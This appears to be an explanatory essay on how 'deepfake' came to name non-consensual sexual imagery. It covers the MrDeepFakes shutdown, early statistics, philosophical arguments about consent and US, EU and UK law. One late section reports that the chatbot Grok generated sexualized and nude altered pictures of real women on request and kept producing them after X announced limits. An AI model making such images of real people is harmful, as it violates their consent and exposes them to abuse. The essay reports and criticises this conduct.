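On 5 May 2025, visitors to MrDeepFakes found a notice that "a critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that the site had lost data and would not return. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) reproduced the notice, which did not name the provider. Some observers connected the closure to a bill against publishing images like those on the site, which the US House of Representatives had passed a week earlier. Bellingcat (2025), an investigative outlet, linked it to reporters' recent approach to a man they believed was behind the site. Both explanations rest on timing, and both could be true.

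Two days after the closure, CBC News (2025) published the results of a joint investigation with Bellingcat and two Danish outlets, Politiken and Tjekdet, naming David Do, a hospital pharmacist in the Toronto area, as "a key person behind" the site. The Logic's *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site* summarized this as him running the site, which goes further than the investigators' wording.

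The Ontario College of Pharmacists, his professional regulator, called the allegations extremely serious in *Statement from OCP* and began looking into them. It has since referred him for a disciplinary hearing. The charge, in *Hearing 4539 for Do, David*, is that he "operated and/or posted to" the site between about January 2018 and May 2025, and that this was conduct unbecoming a pharmacist. The wording would cover someone who had only posted there. As of July 2026, the college had not set a hearing date and the allegation was unproven.

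Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether the bill and the closure together reduced activity elsewhere. They counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They used each site's other pornographic categories to estimate how many sexual deepfakes people would have posted there if neither event had happened, a method known as synthetic control. The actual numbers did not fall below the estimate for long on any of the sites, and they often rose above it.

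Some of that increase may have had other causes, since it began before either event on one site and image generators were improving throughout the period. The study also leaves out MrDeepFakes viewers who never moved to another site. But makers who wanted to move had an easier time than in 2018, when they had to start a new site. One of the three sites already had 12,151 contributors in its section for fakes, more than six times the number that Han and colleagues counted on MrDeepFakes.

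## How did a username become the name of a harm, and does the name fit?

The user who posted the first videos combined "deep learning" and "fake" to make his name. The name was already plural, so people could easily use it for the videos as well as for him. By January 2018 a subreddit had the same name, and within weeks journalists were using it for this kind of pornography, though they did not expect readers to know it. On 31 January The Next Web still used "AI-made fake celebrity porn" in its headline. A week later Hern's headline had "deepfakes" in quotation marks, with "face-swap porn" as an explanation.

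Two weeks after Reddit's ban, the word had a much wider meaning. On 21 February the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron published *Deepfakes*, an essay on the national security site Lawfare. They told readers to get used to the word and defined it as "digital manipulation of sound, images, or video to impersonate someone" or to make it appear that a person did something. This definition requires neither sex nor a face swap. They also wrote that such fakes were becoming too realistic for an unaided observer to detect, and called them imitation "designed to mislead and deceive". Taken strictly, this description would exclude the videos the word came from, because Cole had found that the Gadot video would not fool a careful viewer, and "deepfakes" had posted his work in a forum for fakes.

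The opening of the essay that Citron posted on a Stanford University site uses the spelling "deep fakes", with a space. Chesney and Citron (2018) kept that spelling in a 68-page law paper in July, applying the term to any fabricated audio or video recording of a real person's words or actions. Written as two words, it looks like an ordinary description, and a reader would hardly guess that it had been somebody's username.

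The broad meaning of "deepfake" is now standard. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, defined a deepfake for listeners in 2026 as content that AI has generated or manipulated to imitate someone else. The philosopher Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, likewise applies the word to sound, still images and video.

### Two readings of early 2018

Chesney and Citron called the sex videos "just the tip of the iceberg". They were more worried about a faked recording of a candidate on the eve of an election, or a faked official announcing a missile strike. They expected two lasting effects: people would believe more false things and have an excuse to reject true but unwelcome evidence. Citron had already written a book on online abuse, and in the essay the two professors also wrote that forcing someone into fake pornography undermines her agency, reduces her to a sexual object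 and can ruin her career. They predicted that stalkers would use such videos.

Cole thought most of the press had its priorities wrong. In her 2018 essay for Vice, she wrote that the story had "blitzed straight past sex and consent" and into worries about fake news. She had spent weeks reading forums where men discussed real women in terms of datasets and training times, and she argued that commentators had to address this before discussing elections. She did not count articles, so her claim is an informed impression. Chesney and Citron's essay partly fits her description, since it covers sexual harm in a few paragraphs and then turns to national security.

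The best early evidence on what people were making comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed deepfake detection software. The report found 14,678 deepfake videos online in June and July 2019, up from 7,964 the previous December. Of the 14,678 videos, 96% were on pornography sites, with 13,254 on sites devoted to deepfakes and 802 on mainstream ones. Everyone the report identified in the pornographic videos on the five largest dedicated sites was a woman, whereas 61% of the people in the YouTube deepfakes were men.

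They found the dedicated sites by searching Google for phrases like "deepfake porn website" and by following links from forums. They also searched for "deepfake" on the ten most popular pornography sites. The same search on YouTube mostly brought up videos about deepfakes, so they counted only channels that published almost nothing but deepfakes. All their sources were in English. They included two sites where some of the videos may have been made without AI.

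A search like this finds fakes that somebody has labelled as fakes. A person forging a politician's confession wants viewers to believe it, and would not upload it under the word "deepfake" or to a channel full of them. The count was therefore very unlikely to include the videos that Chesney and Citron feared, and the 96% is a share of openly labelled fakes in 2019. Writers have often treated it as a current share of all deepfakes. Kirkpatrick was still citing it as a recent finding in 2026, although it predates the image generators that people now use.

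Even so, it supports Cole on the main point. Eighteen months after commentators began to worry about forged speeches, people were making thousands of pornographic videos of women, and few forged speeches had come to light. But the number of videos is a poor measure of political damage, because a single video can cause it, even if the video is real. Ajder and colleagues describe a New Year's address by Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, who had been out of sight for months after a stroke. He looked odd, and a rival politician and many others called the video a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup, citing the video as proof that something was wrong with him. Forensic analysts found no sign of manipulation. In Malaysia the same year, a minister's supporters dismissed a sex tape as a deepfake, though experts found no sign of tampering in that video either. Chesney and Citron had predicted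 this sort of disbelief, which required only that people knew the word "deepfake".

Some cases fit both readings. In 2018 people in India circulated a pornographic deepfake of Rana Ayyub, an investigative journalist. Strangers wrote to ask her rates for sex, and she went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations. She has said she censored herself afterwards. Real Life's *Body Doubles*, an early essay on the subject, mentions a similar video of the feminist critic Anita Sarkeesian that stayed on Pornhub for at least a month despite the site's ban. The makers of such videos can silence a woman in public life even if nobody believes she took part.

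### The face and the body

Cole interviewed a minor YouTube celebrity who barely held back tears when she described finding out about a deepfake of herself. Her middle-school-age viewers had come across the video and wanted to know whether it was really her. She was not famous enough, as Gadot was, for the video to seem implausible, and she had to answer them.

404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can't Leave Sex Workers Behind* points out that every deepfake involves at least two people, and that the one whose face has disappeared is almost always a sex worker who chooses carefully who may see her body. Grace Evangeline, a pornographic performer, told Cole that performers were used to people sharing their films without permission, but that faking a sex scene took away the celebrity's consent, which mattered on film as much as in private. Alia Janine, who had retired from the industry, said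 the videos disrespected the performers as well as the actresses, and that some men saw women as objects to manipulate. A performer to whom Cole showed an early deepfake asked what happened to the property rights of people who made their living from pornographic films.

*Body Doubles* argues that privacy is the wrong basis for the performers' complaint, because a court would probably find that a woman who had willingly published a sexual film could not expect privacy in it. The essay instead proposes bodily integrity, the right to decide what happens to one's body, and extends that right to pictures of the body. It cites women whose real nude photographs had leaked, several of whom compared the experience to rape or described strangers passing their bodies around. Their accounts are only indirect evidence about fakes, because the photographs were real. ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are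 hurting adult content creators* (2026) applies a similar idea to deepfakes, using the term "embodied harms" for physical and psychological damage to the person.

In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) see combining parts of different women as a form of objectification in itself. The maker creates a pliable character who cannot consent to anything because she does not exist.

Performers now also find their own faces in the fakes. Morgpie, a performer and streamer, told KQED that people had taken her colleagues' paywalled videos and altered them to show things the women had never agreed to do. At one point she paid more than $1,000 a month to have leaked material removed. Asked why this should bother someone who makes pornography, she said she makes it at home and within her own boundaries.

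### When nobody is deceived

In all these cases, the woman found out or strangers saw the video. In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman imagined a case in which neither could happen. Someone makes a pornographic deepfake from pictures that another person has posted publicly, using technology that guarantees that the person will never learn of it and nobody else can see it. Öhman thinks most people would still call this wrong, though he admits he has no data. The same people would not normally condemn a private sexual fantasy. Yet both are images built from public information, and under these conditions neither seems to harm anyone. He calls this the pervert's dilemma. Either the private deepfake is acceptable, or the fantasy is wrong, or some difference between them matters.

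Öhman argues that the private video, considered alone, is no worse than the fantasy. But men make and watch nearly all deepfake pornography, and most of it shows women who have not agreed to it. He argues that the practice helps to degrade women as a group, even if no single video does. Fantasies can also have objectionable content, but having them is not a practice that depends on inequality between men and women. He therefore condemns the practice of making deepfake pornography but not fantasizing.

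On this view, the woman in the video has no complaint of her own. Kirkpatrick objects that if the victim were a rich, white, heterosexual Western man, most people would think the maker had wronged him too. He thinks the oppression of women explains why most cases are so serious, but not why making the video is wrong. In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn (2025) finds the same gap in arguments about harm to women as a group.

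Kirkpatrick's own explanation is that people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their image, and that a deepfake maker can violate that interest without doing any harm. He compares the maker to a trespasser who crosses someone's land without damaging anything. In another example, a creditor steals his debtor's chequebook and forges a cheque for the £50 she owes him. He receives only what he is due, but he has made a decision that belonged to her. Kirkpatrick argues that a fantasy stays in the mind, whereas a deepfake maker uses data from the person's face to manufacture a performance. He concedes that his argument may not persuade people who feel there is nothing wrong with making such a video and keeping it private. Story and Jenkins, two philosophers he quotes, doubt that doing so is inherently wrong.

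The argument may also apply too broadly. If using somebody's face to generate a performance without permission is wrong, then the people who put Nicolas Cage into *Raiders of the Lost Ark* wronged him as well. Benn claims more narrowly that making a sexual image of a person requires that person's consent, just as sex does, and that consenting to one does not mean consenting to the other. Someone who films guests having sex in a rented flat without their consent wrongs them, even if they consented to the sex. Benn argues that consent is still required when the maker starts with an innocent photograph and adds the sexual content later.

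Benn also gives the performer a claim. She argues that a photograph of someone from the neck down is still a photograph of that person, even if nobody could identify them from it. By that reasoning, a performer who agreed to one film has not agreed to another that somebody makes from it, whoever's face is added. This fits the 2017 videos better than Öhman's answer does, because it covers both women and allows for harmless face swaps. It does not fully resolve his dilemma, since someone who sees no difference between a private picture and a private thought can still ask why only the picture needs consent. But "deepfakes" posted his videos publicly, so judging what he did does not require settling the private case.

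### Rival names

"Deepfake" is too broad a name for the harm, because it also covers the cloned voice that a fraudster uses to rob a company and an artist's satirical video of Mark Zuckerberg. It is too narrow as well, because it leaves out the hand-edited pictures on r/CelebFakes, which used women in much the same way.

Reddit's term, "involuntary pornography", makes consent the central issue and applies to both real and fake images. "Revenge porn", which Discord and Pornhub used to explain their bans, does the same, but it implies revenge, a motive that few of the buyers on MrDeepFakes gave. *Body Doubles* quotes a victim who said the phrase "trivializes what felt to me like rape".

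Many scholars prefer "image-based sexual abuse". Sophie Maddocks, a researcher interviewed in Annenberg School for Communication's *What Is Deepfake Porn and Why Is It Thriving*, studies both leaked nude photographs and AI-generated pornography under that term. It describes what one person does to another, and it will still apply when the software changes. It is the most accurate of these names for the videos of 2017. But calling a video "abuse" assumes an answer to Öhman's question about videos that nobody else ever sees.

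### The words in the law

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The act's full title includes the word "deepfakes", but the offence concerns a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate image made with AI or any other technology that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. A hand-edited picture can therefore qualify, while a fake with obvious glitches, like some from 2017, might not. The victim must also be identifiable by her face, likeness or some other distinguishing feature, so the act is little help to a performer whose face has been replaced.

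The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a "deep fake" as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". People who publish such material generally have to disclose that it is artificial. This rule addresses deception, the danger Chesney and Citron emphasised, so someone who clearly labels a sexual video as fake complies with it. The EU addressed consent in a separate directive that year on violence against women, which requires member states to criminalise sharing such videos without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm.

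In its 2024 manifesto, quoted in New Statesman (2025), Britain's Labour Party pledged to ban "the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes", but the offences in England and Wales do not use the word "deepfake". The Online Safety Act 2023 covers sharing a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" someone in an intimate state without consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the offences of creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, and of asking someone else to create one. A person can therefore break the law by making such an image and never showing it to anyone, which puts Parliament closer to Benn's view than to Öhman's.

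### Fakes without a face swap

In late 2025, users of the social network X began writing requests such as "put her in a bikini" under photographs that women and girls had posted of themselves. Grok, the chatbot built into X, replied in public with an altered picture. KQED reported that some pictures were fully nude and that some users also asked for blood and bruises. The requests were at their worst in January 2026, when X announced measures to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. NBC News later reported that Grok was still producing sexual deepfakes of real women.

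In these pictures, the software kept each woman's own face and generated a body for her, so the user swapped no faces and took no performer's film. The user needed only the one picture she had posted, and not the hours of training that FakeApp required. The result appeared under her own post, where she and her followers would see it, whereas the members of r/CelebFakes had mostly shown their fakes to one another. Morgpie said that she spent every day hiding replies and blocking people, and that she did not want to post. "Involuntary pornography" is an awkward name for a picture of a woman in a bikini, and many of these pictures fall outside the Take It Down Act, which covers only nudity and sexual acts.

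In August 2026 a 404 Media reporter used the name "subtlefakes" for a less conspicuous kind of fake. X users were altering real red-carpet photographs of actresses to make a dress slightly more revealing or a body slightly larger, or generating gym selfies that the women had never taken. Some carried Grok's watermark. The reporter, who had been among the first journalists to see the Gadot video, doubted that he would notice these fakes while scrolling. He did not count the fakes, but he saw many accounts posting them to millions of views. He thought the most likely motive was the share of advertising revenue that X pays popular accounts.

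The actress Xochitl Gomez posted one set of original photographs beside the fakes. In one original she smiles over her shoulder in a car park, while in the altered versions she is bending over or has a hand on her bottom. The altered pictures contain no face swap, nudity or sexual act, so neither the 2017 meaning of "deepfake" nor the Take It Down Act covers them. They fit the EU's definition because they look real.
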